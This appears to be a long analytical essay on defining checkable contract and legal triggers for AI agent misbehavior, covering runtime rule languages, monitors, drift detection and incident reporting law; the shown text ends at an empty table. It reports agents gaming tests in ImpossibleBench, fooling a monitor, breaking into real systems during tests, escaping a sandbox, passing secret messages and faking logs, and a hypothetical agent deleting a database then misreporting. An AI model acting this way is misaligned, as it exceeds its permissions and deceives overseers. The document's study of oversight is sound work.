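*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts that engineers have already proved sound, and ensuring that the systems always halt. If a system always halts and its input has a fixed length, someone could in principle test every input. This is impractical even for a 300-bit input, which has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

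An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a less demanding method that checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any that fail with a harmless one. For example, a payment system can refuse any large payment that lacks an approval. This guarantees that no such payment goes through that system, whatever the agent's code contains.

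*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a proof about a system that halts covers only that system. If the system can rewrite itself, no general method can determine whether the guarantee will still hold after the next change. This is a serious objection to a permanent certificate, but it matters less for the payment system, as long as the agent can't rewrite that too.

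A trigger is much easier to check than a guarantee because it covers only what the agent has already done. The auditor has a finite log of those actions, and searching it for a large payment with no approval is routine. Rice's theorem is therefore a problem for a supplier who wants to certify all of an agent's future conduct, but it doesn't prevent a supplier from agreeing to pay for recorded breaches.

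### Six kinds of misbehavior

The table sorts misbehavior by the evidence needed to prove it, with a possible trigger for the purchasing agent in each case.

| Kind of misbehavior | Evidence needed | Possible trigger | Where precision is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | One log entry | The agent changes a supplier's bank details | The agent could create a second record for the same supplier, with new details |
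| Breached limit | A running total | The agent pays one supplier more than $50,000 in a calendar month | Two branches of one firm could count as one supplier or two |
| Bad outcome with a disputed cause | A loss, and proof of what caused it | The factory stops for lack of a part that the agent was supposed to order | The part may have run out because of a late delivery or a wrong stock count |
| Omission | A complete log and a clock | An approved invoice is still unpaid after 30 days | The supplier may have agreed to wait |
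| Pattern across runs | Many comparable runs | Out of 400 identical test bids under each of two supplier names, the agent accepts at least 40 more under one name | Small biases escape, and real bids are rarely identical |
| Intent to deceive | Evidence of what the agent knew | The agent reports that it obtained three quotes, and the log contains fewer | The report may be an honest mistake |

A bad outcome, such as a factory standing idle for two days, is often easy to measure, but people may disagree about whether the agent caused it. One way to avoid that dispute is to require two facts that can be checked in the log, namely that the factory stopped and that the agent had ordered the missing part later than the contract required. This trigger would still fire if the order was late but a strike would have delayed the part anyway, and it would not fire if the agent ordered on time but chose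 the wrong size.

Intent is the hardest part of misbehavior to write as a checkable condition. The company can use the log to prove that the agent's report of three quotes was false. To prove that the agent lied, it would also have to show that the agent had the right number available and gave the wrong one to mislead. The agent might have counted a price list as a quote, or lost track of an earlier part of a long task. Legal definitions that depend on intent have the same problem. A contract can avoid it by penalizing any false report, but the supplier then also pays for its agent's honest mistakes.

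### Rule languages for agents

Several groups have built languages for writing such conditions so that software can check them while an agent works. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) give this rule for an agent that can send money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to make a transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it pauses the agent and asks the user for permission. In AgentSpec, "trigger" means only the event. In insurance contract terms, the trigger is the event and the check together, and the line that begins with "enforce" is the consequence. The purchasing agent's rule would have a payment as its event and would check that the amount was above $10,000 with no approval on record.

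The rule's wording is exact, but a programmer still has to write the function that decides who is a family member. Wang and colleagues imagine a user who often sends money to a son called Bob. If the function only compares names, the agent can pay a new employee called Bob without asking.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first, which wrote and ran code, was given 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. It refused many of them but tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is above 90%. The difference seems to come from two categories in which the agent ran 58 programs that lacked the fault the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs.

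The researchers then read the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. All the false alarms came from four categories in which every flagged program was harmless. The rule for one of these categories flagged any program that unpacked stored data using a method attackers can exploit, but the test data was harmless.

The second agent controlled a robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, though its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. The third agent was a self-driving car. With rules, it obeyed traffic laws every time in eight situations where it had previously broken them. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds, while the code agent took about 25 seconds per task.

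These are good results for hazards that the rule writers knew about in advance. Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules from a description and a few examples, then tested those rules on new cases. The rules stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the robot, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous actions. Some failures came from vague requirements. When asked for a rule against pouring liquids in unsafe ways, the model banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

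By October 2026, enough systems of this kind existed that *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, which lists them, did not claim rules about the order of an agent's actions as a new idea. One of the systems is described in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AgentSpec and similar tools judge each action separately and so miss violations spread over several steps. Its main example is software that helps a self-driving car detect moving objects. An agent estimated how the camera was moving, skipped a required check of the estimate, and used it to produce the final image. Each step looked normal, and the final image passed its own check.

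The broken rule required the agent to validate such an estimate before using it, which has the same form as requiring approval before payment. The software records the whole run and compares each new step with that record. If a rule requires something to happen later, the software checks at the end of the run whether it happened.

On 152 runs that people had labeled, Li and colleagues caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of their alarms were correct. About one alarm in ten was therefore false, which is acceptable for a tool that pauses an agent but high for one that takes a supplier's deposit. The share of false alarms would be higher where violations were rarer. Li and colleagues also checked 216 runs of published add-ons for agents and confirmed violations in 34. One of these violations led to the discovery of a defect in NVIDIA's instructions, which the company acknowledged.

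All of these systems depend on what the log contains. VIGIL can detect that an agent ran a script, but not what happens inside it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that rules about an agent's history need a reliable record of where each piece of data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends such records across several agents, which matters if one agent approves a payment that another makes.

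*Sapien* (2026) uses policies that list the sequences of actions an agent may take, instead of the usual list of forbidden actions, and its software blocks any action that doesn't fit a permitted sequence. This prevents misbehavior that nobody anticipated, but it also blocks useful actions the policy omits. For conditions too vague to program, the policy can include a sentence in plain English, and a language model decides whether it applies. That is reasonable for blocking an action. In a bond, it would bring back the adjudication that the contract was meant to avoid, because a language model would have to judge whether the condition was met.

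### Tests that only a cheat should pass

Another way to make misbehavior provable is to design a task with no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this for programming agents. Programmers usually check code with automatic tests, which run the code and compare the result with an expected answer. Agents sometimes cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and ordinarily someone has to read the code to find out.

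Zhong and colleagues took 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, which uses bugs in real software projects. They made two versions of each task. In one, they changed the expected answer in one test so that correct code would fail it. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent that passed every test must therefore have disobeyed its instructions.

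That inference depends on the tasks being impossible. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the known correct solution and on the original, unrepaired code. If either passed, they threw the task out, which removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed answer and 3.4% of those with a contradiction. LiveCodeBench had no standard solutions, so they could not run this check there.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed answer. Newer models have replaced all three models, so the rates are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

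Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls and changed its answer on the second one. One GPT-5 solution created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that it could match two different expected answers.

On LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests contradicted the description, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under looser instructions and in 1% under the strictest. But the loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. An agent that passed the tests had obeyed one instruction and disobeyed the other. A trigger based on those instructions would penalize the agent for a contradiction its principal wrote.

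Letting agents stop and flag a SWE-bench task for a human also helped. GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating. Most of the few solutions that still passed seemed to be written broadly enough to handle unexpected cases, so a pass did not always mean that the agent had set out to cheat.

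Zhong and colleagues knew which runs involved cheating, so they could measure how well a language model monitor detects it by reading the record. On LiveCodeBench, two Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating. On the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, the weaker model caught 42–50% and the stronger one 57–65%. In one run the monitor missed, the agent was supposed to replace an outdated setting in a database program but kept giving priority to the old one, as the altered test required. The monitor accepted the agent's explanation that this would keep older software working. Zhong and colleagues could prove that the agent broke its instructions, but could not tell whether it meant to deceive or had misunderstood the task.

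A company could test its purchasing agent by asking for quotes from three firms on a part that only one firm sells. If the agent reports that it got all three, the report must be false. But most parts have several sellers, and an agent that reports three quotes for an ordinary part has probably obtained them, so the test proves misbehavior only in runs the company has set up this way.

Planted tasks could still support a bond if the supplier agreed to forfeit money whenever its agent failed one. The payout would then depend on how the agent behaves when honest work cannot succeed, which may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary purchasing, where honest work usually succeeds. Agents in ImpossibleBench cheated somewhat more when they could keep resubmitting after a failure, perhaps because their honest attempts had not worked.

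## Can "out of distribution" serve as a trigger?

A cautious company might suspend its purchasing agent, without waiting for a mistake, whenever the work goes "out of distribution", such as when invoices first arrive in yen. Before a contract can use that phrase, someone has to decide how far the work must differ from the agent's tests and how to measure the difference.

### Three kinds of change

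Covariate shift occurs when an agent's inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. Neither kind of shift necessarily leads to more mistakes, and mistakes can increase without either.

| What happens to the purchasing agent | New inputs? | New right answers? | More mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices arrive in yen, and the agent converts them correctly | Yes | No | No |
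| Invoices arrive in yen, and the agent reads them as dollars | Yes | No | Yes |
| A tax rule changes, and the agent keeps applying the old one | No | Yes | Yes |
| A tax rule changes, and the agent looks up the new one | No | Yes | No |
| The agent's supplier installs a worse language model | No | No | Yes |

Using novelty as an index for mistakes carries basis risk, meaning that the index and the actual mistakes may not match. Even a trigger that detected new inputs perfectly would suspend an agent that correctly handled yen for the first time. It would also fail to fire if an agent applied the wrong tax rule to every invoice of a familiar kind.

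*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) gives the example of a hospital program that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, the inputs change, but the predictions should stay accurate because the training data included many such patients. The predictions could fail if the new patients were much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe made the infection especially severe in children. With the new microbe, the patients' records might look the same as before.

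In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a warning should depend on whether a distribution shift is harmful, not on its type. Real shifts often combine types. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, and mutations may also change its symptoms.

### The limits of detecting novelty

Any test for novelty needs a sample of normal conditions for comparison. For the purchasing agent, that sample could be the invoices its engineers used in their tests.

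A model trained on normal inputs can estimate how likely each new input is, but low likelihood can be an unreliable sign of novelty. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes how several such models failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar data, and could even rate the unfamiliar data as more likely. The proposed explanation is that a likely input may still be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Testing whether inputs were typical worked in many of the difficult cases, though the results varied drastically between models on the same data.

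A more basic limit is that no detector can guarantee better results than chance against every possible kind of novelty. Suppose a detector flags 1% of normal invoices. If the business then starts receiving only the kinds of invoice the detector doesn't flag, the distribution has changed but the detector never fires. The same kind of change would defeat any detector. Harmful changes can also escape. A fraudster might copy a real supplier's invoice and alter only the account number, which the detector may ignore.

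Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when an algorithm can learn to recognize data from classes absent from its training. They found a condition that must hold for such learning to be possible, and proved that the learning is impossible in several settings. They noted that some practical problems may fall outside those settings. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, and finds that learning becomes possible in some cases where it had been proved impossible.

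A contract can avoid the problem by naming a specific change. "The agent receives an invoice in a currency that does not appear in its test set" is easy to check with one log entry and a list of the currencies in that set. But this leaves a specification gap for every change that nobody listed, such as invoices in a new language or for a new kind of goods.

### A test that can run forever

Counting mistakes avoids the need to define novelty, but repeated checks make false alarms likely. Suppose an auditor checks a batch of the agent's payments every week, using a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over 100 weeks, an agent that never changed would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it, even on a stable system. The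 auditor could compensate by making each weekly test stricter, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the usual corrections make it much harder to detect real changes.

A sequential test lets the auditor look after every payment. One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. Imagine a skeptic who starts with a stake of $1 and repeatedly bets that the agent has become worse. The odds are fair if the agent has not changed, so in that case the skeptic gains nothing on average. The skeptic also can't go into debt. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often luck alone can make the skeptic rich:

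P(the stake ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the agent hasn't changed, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. A trigger that fires at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, however long the betting continues.

Suppose the agent normally makes errors in 2% of payments, and the skeptic bets that the rate is now 6%. An error is three times as likely at the higher rate (0.06 / 0.02), so each error multiplies the stake by 3. Each correct payment multiplies it by 0.94 / 0.98, or about 0.959. These odds are fair at a 2% error rate because the expected multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94 / 0.98) = 1.

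| Errors in the first 100 payments | Stake after 100 payments |
|---|---|
| 2 | $0.15 |
| 5 | $4.60 |
| 7 | $45 |
| 8 | $142 |

It takes eight errors to cross the $100 line, but a cluster of errors can set off the trigger sooner. For example, five errors in the first 26 payments would be enough.

If the true error rate were 6% from the start, the trigger would fire after about 190 payments on average. At 4%, it would take well over a thousand, and at 3% it would probably never fire. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a similar relation for another test, where the expected delay is shorter for more harmful changes.

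The 1% limit also depends on the baseline. If the parties wrote 2% into the contract but the agent's normal rate had always been 3%, the chance of a false alarm could be nearly 20%. The limit applies to each agent separately, so a supplier with 1,000 unchanged agents, each under a bond like this one, could expect to forfeit up to ten bonds by mistake.

A long record of good work makes the test slower. After 1,000 payments at a 2% error rate, the stake would typically be less than a millionth of a cent, and a rise to 6% would then take about 900 payments to detect instead of 190. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every payment and raising an alarm when any of them crosses its line. This gives a weaker guarantee, because a line of $100 ensures only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 payments. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 payments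 would require a line of $10,000. If the bond runs for a year at a time, it may be simpler to restart a single test at each renewal and accept a 1% risk of a false alarm every year.

### Testing for harm

In practice, nobody knows an agent's normal error rate exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this in three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on a sample from normal conditions, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
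2. As new results arrive, calculate a lower limit for the average error rate since the system went into use. This limit has to remain valid however often someone checks it.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than an agreed tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, whatever form the change takes, but this guarantee requires a larger margin. In one simulation, a 5-point rise in errors counted as significant, and the uncertainty from a baseline of 1,000 examples added about 2.5 points to that.

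They also trained a network to read handwritten digits, then gave it distorted images and tested for a 10-point rise in errors. Only shifting the digit's position was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In a similar test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently did significant harm. A trigger for novelty could have fired for every distortion, including those the networks handled well.

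Because this method averages over the whole period of use, it can be slow to detect a late change. If the purchasing agent made errors in 2% of its first 1,000 payments and 12% of later ones, the average would reach 7% only after another 1,000 payments.

WATCH is faster. It measures how far each prediction missed and ranks the miss against earlier ones. If nothing has changed, a new miss is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the software bets against this, much as the skeptic does. When the inputs change mildly, the software gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones and raises an alarm only if the misses still look unusual. A second monitor examines the inputs alone. If both monitors detect a change, the inputs have probably changed too much for the software to adjust, but if only the main one does, the right answers have probably changed.

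Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches on concept shifts, with a 1% limit on false alarms for both. On medical spending records, WATCH detected the change after an average of 116 cases, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected it after 537. On superconductor data, the averages were 173 and 803.

The comparison is not quite even, since a ranking test checks for any change in the pattern of misses, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test checks for a rise in errors. A ranking test without WATCH's adjustments raised an alarm on the medical data after a shift that had made the system's predicted ranges more reliable. WATCH adjusted to that shift and raised no alarm. A contract that penalized the agent's supplier for every alarm from the unadjusted test could penalize it for an improvement.

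Early versions of the paper also contained a false theorem. Prinster and colleagues discovered that it was missing an assumption when they used Claude Opus 5 to review their theory, and they added the assumption. The version of WATCH that they tested already met it, so their results are still valid. Anyone who writes a guaranteed false-alarm rate into a bond should have the proof checked first.

### When the right answers are late or missing

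All of these tests require knowing which results were wrong. The purchasing agent's company might learn that only when a supplier complains or an auditor reviews the payment months later. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that the right answers are usually not available when a detector has to decide. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee still holds when the answers are delayed, but the delay also makes the alarm late.

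Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train one model to predict where another will make large errors, and raise an alarm when too many new cases look risky. This limits false alarms only if cases that look risky but turn out fine do not become more common, and no one can check that without the right answers.

The test used US census data and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each model was trained on one state's data from 2014, then applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averaged the predicted errors, detected only 1%. The alarms are useful warnings, but a method that misses about half of the harmful shifts would let many failing agents keep their bonds. If the tax rule changes and the invoices look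 exactly as they did before, no method that examines only invoices can detect the change.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a model's error rate from a few true answers and many supplied by another model. The method uses the true answers to measure how much the other model's answers distort the estimate, then subtracts that distortion. The guarantee therefore holds even if the other model is poor, though a better one gives faster alarms.

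In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. Each step included one question with a true answer and 15 without. The model's average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 when it used all the questions, and at about step 530 when it used only those with true answers. The improvement from the extra questions is modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most suppliers would accept in a bond.

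*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential testing to individual agent runs. A verifier, which can be another language model, scores each step, and the test estimates how much more typical the scores are of failed runs than of successful ones. On the HotpotQA question set, the researchers allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs. Using the verifier's scores directly caught 84% of the failures but flagged 60% of the successes. The sequential test caught 78% of the failures and flagged 31% of the successes.

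A version that relied on Ville's inequality flagged 41% of the successes, slightly over the limit. The inequality requires fair odds, but the software had to estimate the odds from past runs. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold based on how high the evidence rose in runs known to have succeeded. A few hundred labeled runs were enough for the limits they tested. A 1% limit would require at least 765 successful runs under their formula and usual settings. That limit would apply to each run, so 10,000 good runs could produce 100 false alarms.

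| Method | What sets off the alarm | Right answers needed during use | Baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Average errors exceed the baseline plus a tolerance | Yes, but they can arrive late | A labeled sample from normal conditions |
| Prinster and colleagues | Misses look unusual even after adjustment | Yes | A labeled sample from normal conditions |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Too many cases look risky | None | Labeled data to train and calibrate the error predictor |
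| Zhang and colleagues | Average errors exceed the baseline plus a tolerance | A few at each step | A small labeled sample and a larger unlabeled one |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | The scores in one run resemble those of failed runs | None | A few hundred labeled runs |

These methods are still new to contracts and regulation. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet applied sequential testing to the evidence used in governance.

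### Malawi's maize

The model that connects an index to the harm can go out of date. In 2015, Malawi's government paid $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up by African states. The policy's model used satellite rainfall data to estimate whether the maize crop had enough water, how many people a shortage would affect, and what it would cost to help them. The policy would pay up to $30 million if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected.

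The harvest failed, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency. The next month, a committee that included UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The insurer's model put the number affected at 20,594, so the policy paid nothing, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid.

The insurer investigated and found that the satellite data matched Malawi's own rain gauges. But the model assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120–140 days to mature, and many had switched to a 90-day variety (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The season's rain was especially bad for the faster maize. Reeves explains that a slower crop can recover if rain comes late, while a dry spell at the wrong time can ruin a 90-day crop.

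Local researchers estimated that 60% of the maize was the faster kind. This correction raised the model's count from 20,594 to about 2 million, above the threshold. The insurer issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million in November 2016. The money arrived in January 2017, eight months after the government would have expected it. The drought response cost an estimated $395 million in total.

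This was a concept shift in the trigger's own model. The same rainfall now led to a different harvest, so a survey of what farmers had planted could have revealed the problem, but checking the rainfall data could not. The insurer told Reeves that data on the change had not been available when the parties set up the model. Reeves replies that the change should not have been a surprise, since the government and its donors had been promoting the faster maize.

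The policy had no agreed procedure for reviewing a decision. Reeves considers this a serious defect, but the German government, one of the insurer's funders, was wary of setting a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met. The eventual payout helped Malawi, but it took months of fieldwork and a new contract, which the trigger was supposed to make unnecessary.

The purchasing agent's trigger could go out of date in a similar way. Suppose the company measures a 2% error rate, then moves all the simple invoices to another system. The agent is as capable as before, but its error rate rises because it now handles only difficult invoices, and its supplier could lose the bond. To prevent this, the contract could require a new baseline every six months and after any major change in the agent's work, and name who measures it.

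### Insuring the result

The German company Munich Re sells a form of AI insurance called aiSure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a performance guarantee that has covered model drift since 2018. The paper uses "drift" to mean that real-world data moves away from the training data and performance silently declines. A performance guarantee only requires measuring that decline, not defining novelty or explaining what changed.

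Leung and colleagues worked from insurers' public materials, which show what a company says it covers but not what it would pay on a particular claim. The product's long time on the market suggests that insurers consider drift insurable, but it is not evidence that payouts are automatic or undisputed.

The supplier of the purchasing agent might promise the company that no more than 3% of payments in any quarter will be wrong, and buy insurance to cover the compensation it would owe if the agent exceeded that limit. It would owe this compensation whether the errors came from yen invoices, a new tax rule or a worse language model. If the agent handled all three well, the supplier would owe nothing.

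Somebody would still have to decide which payments were wrong, and checking all of them might cost too much. Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of 200 payments each quarter, and the supplier must pay if more than six are wrong. An agent with a true error rate of 2%, well within the promise, would fail about 11% of the time through bad luck in the sample, so the supplier could expect to pay about once every nine quarters.

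## How do existing definitions of AI misbehavior perform on real incidents?

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have defined AI incidents that trigger legal consequences, usually a duty to tell the authorities. AI developers have written similar conditions into their own safety policies. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations' systems during their developers' tests. These break-ins mostly did not meet the legal definitions or the developers' conditions, even though something had plainly gone wrong.

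### Four events that count in three states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, governs companies that train the largest AI models. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which recognizes four kinds of incident:

1. Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training.)
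2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk." Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

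| Part of the definition | What someone can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Computing power used in training, above 10^26 operations | Which later changes to a model are "material" |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries, and damage above $1 billion | Whether the model "materially contributed" |
| Loss of control | Whether anyone was hurt | What counts as losing control |
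| Deception | Whether a statement or log entry was false | Whether it was "deceptive," and whether it shows "materially increased" risk |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | When the developer "discovered" the incident |

The measurable words in these definitions are mostly about harm, while applying the words about conduct mostly takes judgement. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them. The required review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident."

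The statute even gives the same phrase two meanings. Stealing a model's weights counts under the whistleblower protections even if the only harm is property damage, but under the reporting rules it counts only if somebody is hurt.

When the trigger fires, the developer must file a report. A large developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, but only if the attorney general sues. Smaller developers of frontier models, with annual revenue of $500 million or less, must also report, but they do not appear in the penalty clause.

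New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, but the reporting deadlines differ. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it did, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The second starting point is easier to prove, because an auditor can ask what facts the developer had and when. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer could say it had seen the evidence but not yet recognized what it meant.

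Earlier versions of both laws covered more incidents. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a New York bill whose "safety incidents" included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Both required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm," but neither required an injury. In California, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

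This made the definitions easier to apply but much less useful as warnings. The older New York wording covered behavior that no user requested, which includes trivial cases such as an agent tidying a folder unasked. Only the phrase about increased risk would have excluded those cases, and people can disagree about what counts as increased risk.

### Serious incidents in Europe

The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident." DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

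- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The threshold is far below California's 50 casualties, and the word "indirectly" covers more incidents in which the AI system was only one of several causes. But every outcome on the list except death requires judgement. The third requires a legal judgement, because a company has to decide whether it has broken the law before it knows whether it must report.

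To make the terms more concrete, draft guidance from the European Commission lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton. A sequential test of an agent's error rate could prove a malfunction by showing that the agent's accuracy had dropped, but the company would still have to connect the malfunction to one of the four outcomes.

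Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which face stricter rules under the Act, to report serious incidents. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

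Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay," as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. The code of practice that these providers can follow to show compliance also treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. This makes it a better match for the events of 2026 than the Act's general definition, although people can still disagree about what counts as "serious."

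The Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes false alarms less harmful, which matters for where to set the threshold.

### Four break-ins during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. In each case, the model was taking a cybersecurity test that required it to find secret information on a fictional target machine. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment left them connected.

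Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

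None of these incidents meets the American definition. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth requires the AI to deceive its developer, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents.

The case of OpenAI is closer. That summer, the company's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Arnold and Llerena went through the deception clause element by element in July:

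- **Did the agents use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?** Perhaps. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide this.
- **Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit the behavior?** Arguably yes. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.
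- **Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** This was the hardest to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody, did limited financial damage, and was a long way from the mass harm that the law describes.

At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Later that month, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation, which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the first element much easier to satisfy, but any 15-day deadline starting from OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 had already passed. Arnold and Llerena had objected to this arrangement, in which a developer needs the results of an investigation to know whether it must file the report that would start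 one.

The definitions also handle ordinary failures poorly. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's customer database after its user told it to leave the database alone, then reports that everything is fine. The American definition doesn't cover the deletion. It doesn't cover the false report either, because its deception clause applies only to deceiving the model's developer, and the agent deceived a customer. Under the European definition, the answer may depend on whether the company kept a backup, since losing records that someone can restore in an hour is probably not serious harm to property.

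The last column of the table below adds a simpler kind of trigger, which fires when a forbidden action appears in the log. For the break-ins, the forbidden action is any connection from the test environment to an outside system. For the database, it is any deletion without approval, which is close to one of the rules Hua and colleagues implemented in their insurance contract.

| Incident | "Critical safety incident" in the three states | "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act | Forbidden action in the log |
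|---|---|---|---|
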